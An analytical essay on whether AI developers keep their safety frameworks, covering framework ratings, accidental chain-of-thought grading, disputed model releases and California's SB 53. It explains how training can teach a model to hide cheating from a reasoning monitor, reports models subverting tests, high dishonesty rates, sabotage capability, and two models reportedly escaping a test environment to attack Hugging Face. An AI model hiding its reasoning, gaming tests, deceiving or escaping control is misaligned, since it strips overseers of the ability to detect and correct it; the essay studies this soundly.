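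No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Companies wrote that risks must not be "severe" or must stay "acceptable", but gave no way to tell when a risk had crossed that line. This may not be simple evasion, because the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to a model's capabilities, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes. The Seoul text nevertheless requires thresholds clear enough to assess whether a company has breached them.

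SaferAI's criterion on risk culture is the most relevant to working norms because it measures whether a framework tries to make attention to risk part of ordinary work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising to build awareness of risk into the daily work of its engineers and product managers, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. The score doesn't measure whether Nvidia does these things. Nvidia's framework scored only 16% overall, so a framework can address how people work and still require little.

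Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both weakened some promises. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible. SaferAI points out that such changes may not reflect what the companies do internally, though neither company clearly justified them.

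Several frameworks also let a company consider what its competitors do. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, another can argue that its own model adds little to the existing risk. Similarly, skippers on Lake Victoria used illegal nets more often when they thought others did. A company might sincerely believe that restraint is pointless if its rivals show none, but the argument also permits a profitable release.

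### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader assessment. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, research and survey responses. Besides frameworks, the indicators cover topics such as test results, harm to users, whistleblowing and military work.

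| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index's grades for frameworks broadly agree with SaferAI's ranking, but they are not an independent check, because the index assesses frameworks under the same four headings. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but still received a D−, largely because they are subject to Chinese regulations.

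The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. By METR's count, these are four of the six companies whose frameworks had everything the Seoul text calls for on thresholds and halting. Anthropic published a long explanation with its change.

Mistral objected to its grade in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It said that because it publishes its models' weights, businesses can add their own safety controls and outsiders can examine the models. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator concerns protecting safeguards from people who retrain a model, which is much harder when anyone can download it. But a company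 can publish both weights and a framework, as Meta has, and the Seoul commitments that Mistral signed make no exception for models with published weights.

Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have graded more generously. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about them.

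### Whether companies obey their own rules

SaferAI scored the text of the frameworks, which doesn't show whether companies follow them, since a company can ignore a strong framework or fully follow a weak one. Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed. The index includes some evidence of conduct but combines it with many other things. None of the three gives a rate of breaches like the 17% that Vollan and colleagues measured among the conserving groups in the grazing game.

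At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. According to SaferAI, xAI released a model without the report its framework had led people to expect. Such cases don't establish how often companies fall short, because journalists and campaigners are more likely to notice a broken promise than one kept quietly.

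Regular outside audits would provide better figures. In the versions that SaferAI assessed, G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews covering only whether it had followed its procedures. Seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing about internal audits.

The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest companies, and what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because "we may pause" is much harder to violate than "we will pause". A rising compliance rate could therefore mean that companies are being more careful or that they have made their rules easier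 to obey.

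## The rule against scoring a model's written reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on how often they broke a narrow training rule. Under this rule, whatever scores a model's work should not have access to the reasoning the model writes along the way. Researchers at both companies had publicly argued for protecting that reasoning, and neither company seems to have gained anything by breaking the rule. The breaches therefore have little in common with the use of illegal nets on Lake Victoria, which gave fishers a larger catch.

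### How a score can change what a model writes

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. In each attempt at a task, called an episode, the model writes out its reasoning (the chain of thought), takes some actions and produces a result, such as a repaired program. A grader then scores the episode. The grader may be code that runs tests, or another language model that reads a record of the attempt. Training makes the model more likely to do whatever led to high scores.

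A model's written reasoning helps people supervise it because the reasoning can reveal things that the result does not. OpenAI describes earlier research in which it gave a model partly written programs and told it to make all the tests pass. A second model read the first one's reasoning and actions, and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

Suppose that a model can cheat in a way that the result does not reveal. The scores in this table are invented.

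| What the model does | Score if the grader sees only the result | Score if the grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 10 | 10 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 10 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes nothing about it | 10 | 10 |

Leaving the cheating out of the reasoning does not raise the model's score if the grader sees only the result. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the score rises from 0 to 10 when the model stops cheating, but also when it keeps cheating without mentioning it. Training could produce either outcome. Either way, someone who read the reasoning later would find fewer admissions of cheating and could not tell which had happened.

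### From a position paper to company practice

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argued for keeping this source of information. Its 41 authors included eleven people from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. They wrote as individuals, so the paper bound none of their employers.

The paper's recommendations were also much weaker than a ban. It asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. It listed scoring the reasoning directly as one of several threats to monitorability, along with new model designs and indirect pressure, such as when training on final answers also changes how a model reasons. It recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models)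 and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Korbak and colleagues also gave reasons to score the reasoning. Scoring might teach a model to reason more safely, or help people supervise work whose results are hard to judge. A developer might decide it was justified if it made a model behave much better and only slightly harder to monitor. They warned that firm commitments to preserve the reasoning in its current form could hinder better safety methods. An engineer who deliberately scored a model's reasoning for one of these purposes would not have contradicted the paper.

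Anthropic later described a stricter practice. In its April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company writes that it does not train against any monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. In other passages, it makes the softer claims that it "aim[s]" not to supervise the reasoning and does not "generally" train models in ways that directly reward reasoning that looks a particular way. These statements describe what the company does or tries to do, and they set no penalty for failure.

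One of the two exceptions was an error. In the other, some of the examples the new model learned to imitate came from earlier models and had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. Anthropic does not call this a mistake, although a filter can also influence what a model learns to write by removing some kinds of reasoning from the examples. So the company's rule seems to have been fairly strict about scoring the reasoning but looser about other uses of it.

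OpenAI carried out some of the position paper's recommendations. It reports on its alignment blog that it added monitorability results to the system cards of four existing models and released test data and code so that other developers could do the same. It made its clearest public statement of intent in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra and called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" (*Safety overview*, 2026). The overview sets no rule about what graders may see.

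The rule, then, was something between a company policy and a working norm among safety researchers. Neither company had made a commitment as firm as the Seoul signatories' promise not to deploy a model above a risk threshold.

### The errors at Anthropic

The error in training Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic says these episodes were limited to using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM tasks. The same error affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

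The 8% measures exposure. Code that checks whether a calculation gives the right number would ignore the reasoning even if it received it. But in some cases the reward came from a preference model, which is trained to judge which outputs are better, and its scores could well have been affected by the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that the error would have put some pressure on the model's reasoning but does not know whether it changed it significantly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model mentions the incident briefly and refers readers to the risk update.

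Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, responded with a post titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post describes two other incidents, which the table lists alongside the error in Mythos Preview.

| Model | Why graders saw the reasoning | How much training it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | No figure given |
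| Claude Opus 4.6 | A separate technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A technical error in three areas of work | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview |

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after noticing the small error in Opus 4.6. Instead, the larger error went unnoticed while several models were trained. Although Redwood does not think these models are very dangerous, it worries that companies will increasingly hand AI development over to AI systems, with less human oversight of each step. If a company cannot be sure that training went as planned, its safety assessments may be falsely reassuring.

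The timing makes the repetition look a little less damning. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally by 24 February. Unless the company found the small error well before it released Opus 4.6, it had little time to apply the lesson. This does not excuse the larger error, because it was already present in Opus 4.6 and a search for similar faults might have uncovered it.

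Redwood also makes some allowances. Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning to argue that its models were safe, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority, and Redwood thinks the company takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter more to it. Redwood also thanks Anthropic for reporting the errors. Two Redwood researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, had co-written the position paper, so the organisation was not neutral about how much the rule matters.

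In the risk update, Anthropic does not explain how the error arose or what it has changed, and part of its account is redacted to protect intellectual property. The company already checked training tasks before using them, looking for ways to cheat and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward, but it admits that these checks missed some problems.

### The errors at OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently not scoring its models' reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had seen the reasoning too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account, which the company had shared with Redwood in draft.

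OpenAI found the problem by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of grading automatically. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, though it is unclear whether that is 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only one portion. The fivefold difference from Anthropic's figure is not a reliable measure of how careful each company was, because they may have counted differently and neither reports how strongly the reasoning influenced the scores.

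Redwood's earlier praise shows how little outsiders can see. To them, a company that never scans its training may look as compliant as one that scans and finds nothing.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much harm. It found no easily measurable difference between the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found the measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately scored models' reasoning, and various amounts of this training did not change the properties it was studying. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any affected model OpenAI had released.

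Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have felt about deploying the affected models. His remaining doubt was mainly about rare statements. If a model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected episodes, and 1.5% of episodes were affected, it would lose points for doing so in about one episode in 67,000 (the review's own figure is ten times too high). Training might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and its average monitorability score might not change. Redwood put the chance that the grading had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

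Frontier training runs are so large that even a very small fraction of one may involve more training than most experiments on the subject, and OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They edited their post to answer Redwood's most important questions, but the reviewer thought it still would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of presenting evidence selectively. Redwood has some reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it wants to do more of these reviews for them, though it has criticized Anthropic.

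### Defaults and miscommunication

Faulty tools and procedures explain these breaches better than norm conflict does. Both companies said they had exposed the reasoning to graders by accident, and OpenAI searched for such cases. If norm conflict were the cause, we would expect to find engineers who thought it bad practice to keep a model's reasoning from its grader. They could have had grounds for this view, since a grader that sees everything may judge better, and the position paper itself lists respectable reasons for supervising the reasoning. But people who break a rule on principle tend to defend what they did, and nobody at either company is on record as doing so.

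The kinds of tasks affected by Anthropic's error also suggest a fault in the tools. The error occurred in computer use, office work and a few technical subjects, where graders can often check the result directly. An engineer who wanted to improve a model's conduct by grading its written reasoning would probably have started with tasks about honesty or harmful requests.

Redwood Research guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel. In this account, any of them could have passed the reasoning to a grader by mistake, and no one person was responsible for preventing this. Giving a grader the complete record of an episode may also have been the easiest way to write the code, in which case the breach came from habit.

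Opus 4 is a different case. Anthropic released it in May 2025, two months before the position paper, and apparently had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning at all, so staff could hardly have broken a rule against doing so. Miscommunication may also have contributed to the later errors, since someone inspecting a grader would not report that it had access to the reasoning unless she knew this was a fault.

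Pressure to finish a model may have tempted the team to skip checks, which would explain why nobody caught the larger error sooner. Redwood estimates that noticing it in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a process for catching such faults before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Skipping checks to save that time would be less serious than breaking the rule for gain, but it would fit what responsible-AI staff told interviewers about launch dates.

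All of this comes from what the companies chose to disclose, and a company would rather admit a bug than a deliberate choice. Interviews with the engineers who wrote the faulty tasks would be better evidence.

### Checks that run automatically

If the cause was a fault in the tools, the remedy is to make the breach easy to detect or hard to commit.

Redwood suggests that a person could read what the grader receives in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is

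0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

so the reader would almost certainly come across the fault. If only 0.01% are faulty, as in the smaller Opus 4.6 error, the chance of finding even one is about 1%, and she would need to read roughly 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance. Redwood therefore proposes concentrating some of the reading on especially influential stages, such as the end of training. The method also works less well before training starts, when there may be no representative sample of tasks to draw from.

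Redwood proposes another test, which software can run on far more episodes than a person could check. A program changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and has the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies between repeated gradings, the grader is using the reasoning. The test doesn't require anyone to judge what each task is for. It could miss a grader that receives the reasoning but rarely reacts to it, so a company would also want to check directly what each grader receives.

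OpenAI's scan is the only one of these remedies known to have worked, in that it found breaches nobody had noticed. It is less certain that the scan will prevent new ones. Redwood hopes it will, and thinks it plausible that OpenAI has now solved this particular problem.

Automated checks suit this rule because the engineers presumably don't want to get around them, unlike the owners of illegal seines in Kenya. If some engineers came to believe that grading the reasoning was good practice, they might look for a way past the checks, or argue for exceptions until the checks covered very little.

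Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have access to training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will publish a report on training incentives and assess whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

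### Keeping the rule and losing the reasoning

A company could obey the rule and still end up with models whose reasoning reveals less. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but that the accidental grading was not the main cause. He suspects that pressure on the models' final answers has spread to their reasoning. Models can also inherit a flaw from earlier models. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview learned partly from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood's review of OpenAI therefore advises activists and company staff not to focus too much on accidental grading.

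OpenAI had previously found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. But in September 2026 it reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The company said it was still investigating. It reported no new grading error, and lower monitorability is not in itself evidence of one.

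By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Measuring monitorability itself can reveal a decline whatever its cause, though this depends on how good the measure is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that needs only an ordinary language model to rate how legible the reasoning is and how much of what matters it covers. The paper also names a change of model design as one way readable reasoning could disappear.

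That concern became more pressing with Astra, which reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared OpenAI's example would make the technique normal across the industry, even if it had not made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. One of them said that reading models' reasoning had been one of the few ways to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. If the technique did make reasoning harder to read, a scan of graders would not detect the problem, because the cause would be the model's design rather than the scoring.

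## Release rules at OpenAI, xAI and Google

AI companies are much more tempted to break a rule about releases than a rule about keeping a model's reasoning away from its graders. A company that holds back a finished model would lose sales and perhaps its lead over rivals, while keeping the reasoning from graders takes some engineering time. Between August 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Google each released a model or an update that, according to critics, its own safety framework did not allow without further safeguards or tests.

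The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, raised all three cases. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the group's findings and argues that companies seem to set aside their safety commitments when these conflict with releasing a model.

### OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could remove bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking. OpenAI was not certain the model could do this but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds in all three of the company's tests.

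OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, and if it is also good at hacking, it might get past the systems that monitor it. The table entry containing the requirement sets no further condition, but in the column beside it OpenAI describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

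OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realised this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

According to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule and thereby California law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which internal experts had confirmed. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI cannot prove the model lacks such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It also thinks OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

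The two readings differ in what OpenAI has to prove.

| | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need the safeguards | Any model rated High in cybersecurity that staff use on a large scale | Only those that also have long-range autonomy |
| If OpenAI thinks a model lacks autonomy | It can argue this in a report on its safeguards | It needs no report |
| Evidence it must have | Tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously | Not specified |

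The critics' reading fits the framework's appendix, which lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. Including it would be odd if a lack of autonomy meant that the safeguards weren't required.

Another part of the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Under long-range autonomy, it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, so the drafters clearly connected those safeguards with autonomy. But if that entry already covers every High model with long-range autonomy, the separate entry for cybersecurity adds almost nothing on OpenAI's reading. The cybersecurity entry makes more sense as a rule for models that are good at hacking, whether or not they have long-range autonomy.

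Outside readers mostly agree with the critics. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. A forum post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, may be the most useful evidence because it predates the dispute. It says that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" requires misalignment safeguards. So the critics' reading was the natural one, though a careful reader could have some doubt about it.

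If the critics are right, OpenAI probably broke the rule. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it admits that this would not be enough for a safeguards report. It does not claim that staff used the model too little for the rule to apply. In its favour, it disclosed all this on the day of the release, and the monitoring suggested that the model rarely acted against its developers' intentions.

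If OpenAI is right, whether it broke its release rules depends on how autonomous the model was, which the company acknowledges it had no robust way to measure. The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it make progress on hard problems over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

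Apollo Research also tested the model and found that it had become much better at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these. But Apollo's tasks were short, so they do not show that the model could sustain a long operation on its own.

The lack of a good test for autonomy soon mattered more. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. After the attack, OpenAI could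 no longer give the same answer for its newer models, though the attack does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

The attack also started another dispute about wording. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached that level, and OpenAI did not answer her questions about this. Johnston pointed out that the definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have demonstrated. But a model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Severity is not part of that test, so the dispute would depend on how new the strategy was and how well Hugging Face was defended.

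### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI's rule was much clearer. In a framework published on 20 August 2025, its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK (xAI, 2025). MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

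Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, without mentioning the company's limit. xAI wrote that the result did not pose "serious concerns", because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. Yet in the same card it acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as the reason for running most of its usual safety tests.

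According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. In the card, xAI claims only that a high rate matters little in such a model, and does not address the threshold. The framework's passage on the threshold makes no exception for coding tools. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may be greater with a model that acts for its user. That is plausible, since a coding model edits files and runs commands, although xAI did not give the model any tools for doing so when it ran MASK.

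A criterion for deployment means little if a model can fail it by 22 percentage points and still go on sale, even though a lawyer could argue that xAI never promised to apply its thresholds. The framework introduces them as ones that the company "may utilize".

Later models came closer to the limit.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | xAI |
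| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Microsoft |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Microsoft |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Gallagher |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model presents a low risk overall. The framework does not specify whether each mode has to pass separately, so it is unclear whether the model met the limit. Gallagher calls the 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking an honesty rate, but she must mean dishonesty, because she describes it as just below the threshold.

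Two results slightly under 50% could mean that xAI had started to train or choose its models with the limit in mind, or they could be a coincidence.

The limit may have been a poor rule. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If so, breaking the rule may have done little harm, though xAI could have dropped or amended it openly.

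### Google's update to Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that uses more computation on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google's framework commits the company to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

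The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days people were using an unannounced model while Google cited tests of the previous one.

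This account comes from the accuser, and the inference about the new model is unconfirmed. The timing fits that inference, but Google could also have finished two related projects in the same month. The comparison is with the ordinary model, so some of the gain on ARC-AGI-2 may have come from extra computation. A high score on abstract puzzles also does not show that a model has become more dangerous.

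Google's first answer was inadequate even if it was accurate. The rule, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much an update improves performance, so a large improvement would require new evaluations whatever the underlying model. Google's second answer could be adequate, because a commitment to evaluate does not necessarily include one to publish. If Google ran the additional tests before the launch and they covered dangerous capabilities, it may have kept its rule and explained itself badly. Gallagher does not report when Google ran the tests or what they measured.

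### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Companies decide most of what their frameworks contain and can change them later. Johnston called OpenAI's alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

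xAI released its coding model before the law took effect, so only the OpenAI and Google releases could have violated it. OpenAI told Nolan in February that it was confident it had complied. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither Gallagher, writing in late March 2026 or afterwards, nor Nolan, writing in July, reports a fine or a lawsuit under SB 53. An investigation could be under way without outsiders knowing about it.

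Gallagher compares the maximum fine of $1 million with OpenAI's value at the time, $730 billion. That is like fining someone who owns $100,000 about 14 cents. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more, if customers or investors cared.

OpenAI has since changed which of its promises the law covers. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets laws such as SB 53. This is now the company's official framework for the purposes of SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI describes it as including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

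The new document defines its second level of cyber risk in almost the same words as the old High threshold, but its sections on risk and mitigation don't require safeguards against misalignment at that level. Instead, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. If OpenAI skipped the misalignment safeguards again, critics could still accuse it of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but they would probably find it harder to show that it had broken the law, and might have to argue that it had made misleading statements.

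This narrows the legal duty without removing anything from the older rule. Gallagher describes a similar split at Anthropic, which published a thinner document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She concludes that outside audits alone would achieve little, since a company can easily pass an audit against a framework that demands almost nothing. Accounting offers an alternative, in which an independent board under a federal regulator, rather than the company, writes the standards that auditors apply.

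Gallagher also gives the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers the law's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too quickly for officials to set the best standards. The two positions are partly compatible, because technical experts could write the standards without working for the companies that have to meet them.

### Competition, drafting and engineering norms

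The evidence that competition drove these decisions is circumstantial. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding, which would have given the company a reason to avoid delay. OpenAI's framework, like several others, lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. But OpenAI did not use this procedure, and its note on the disputed rule does not mention competitors.

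Unclear drafting partly explains OpenAI's case, since the rule and its supposed condition are in different columns. It explains little at Google, where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a material increase, but probably not about whether an increase of this size does. It hardly explains xAI's decision, because 71.9% is above 50% on any reading.

The rule's wording also cannot explain why OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of release. In the grazing game, the experimenter decided what counted as a breach, whereas an AI company interprets its own rule when it has a product ready to sell. OpenAI also had time to clarify the rule. In November 2025, about three months before the rule first mattered, OpenAI wrote in the system card for an earlier coding model that it expected models to reach the High level in cybersecurity "in the near future".

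There is no direct evidence that engineering norms drove any of the three decisions. No engineer involved says in these accounts that waiting for safeguards or tests would have been bad practice. The closest thing to it is a passage in OpenAI's framework that gives more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated evaluations that can keep pace. This shows that the company adapted its safety tests to a faster schedule, but not that engineers thought the schedule was right, as they would if it were a working norm.

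xAI's model card comes closer to a defence on principle. Engineers commonly expect a test to match a product's purpose, and some may have thought it silly to block a coding tool over its answers to questions unrelated to code. If they did, the limit conflicted with a working norm. But the same argument would appeal to a manager who simply wanted to release the model. xAI had also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported, so it may have paid little attention to such rules in general.

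At Google, the first answer could reflect a habit of testing each underlying model once and treating new modes as part of that model. That would explain why a spokesperson saw nothing missing, but not a decision to keep quiet about a new model, if that is what happened.

Engineers may have had little influence on the outcome anyway. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy a model, but the company's leaders make the final decision and may do so without the group. Leaders can also slow down, and in August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. By then its models had attacked another company, so continuing at full speed had become riskier for OpenAI as well as everyone else.

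Internal records could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI promises in its framework to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and to let employees request a summary. If staff read the misalignment rule as the critics do until GPT-5.3-Codex was almost ready, and only then discovered the condition about autonomy, temptation would be the most likely explanation. If earlier documents already contained the condition, OpenAI's account of a badly worded rule would be much more convincing. Evidence of a norm conflict would be different. For example, engineers might have objected that the safeguards were the wrong way to build or release a coding model, whatever the deadline.

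## Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

OpenAI, xAI and Google were accused of releasing models against their own rules. Anthropic changed its strictest rule before it had to choose whether to break it. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to stop training or releasing models with inadequate safeguards, because it thought keeping the pledge might soon mean falling behind less careful competitors.

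### If-then commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments, which require the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

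Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last to include the pledge to pause. The table simplifies that version's thresholds. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.

| If a model can | Then Anthropic needs |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state groups |
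| Substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define |
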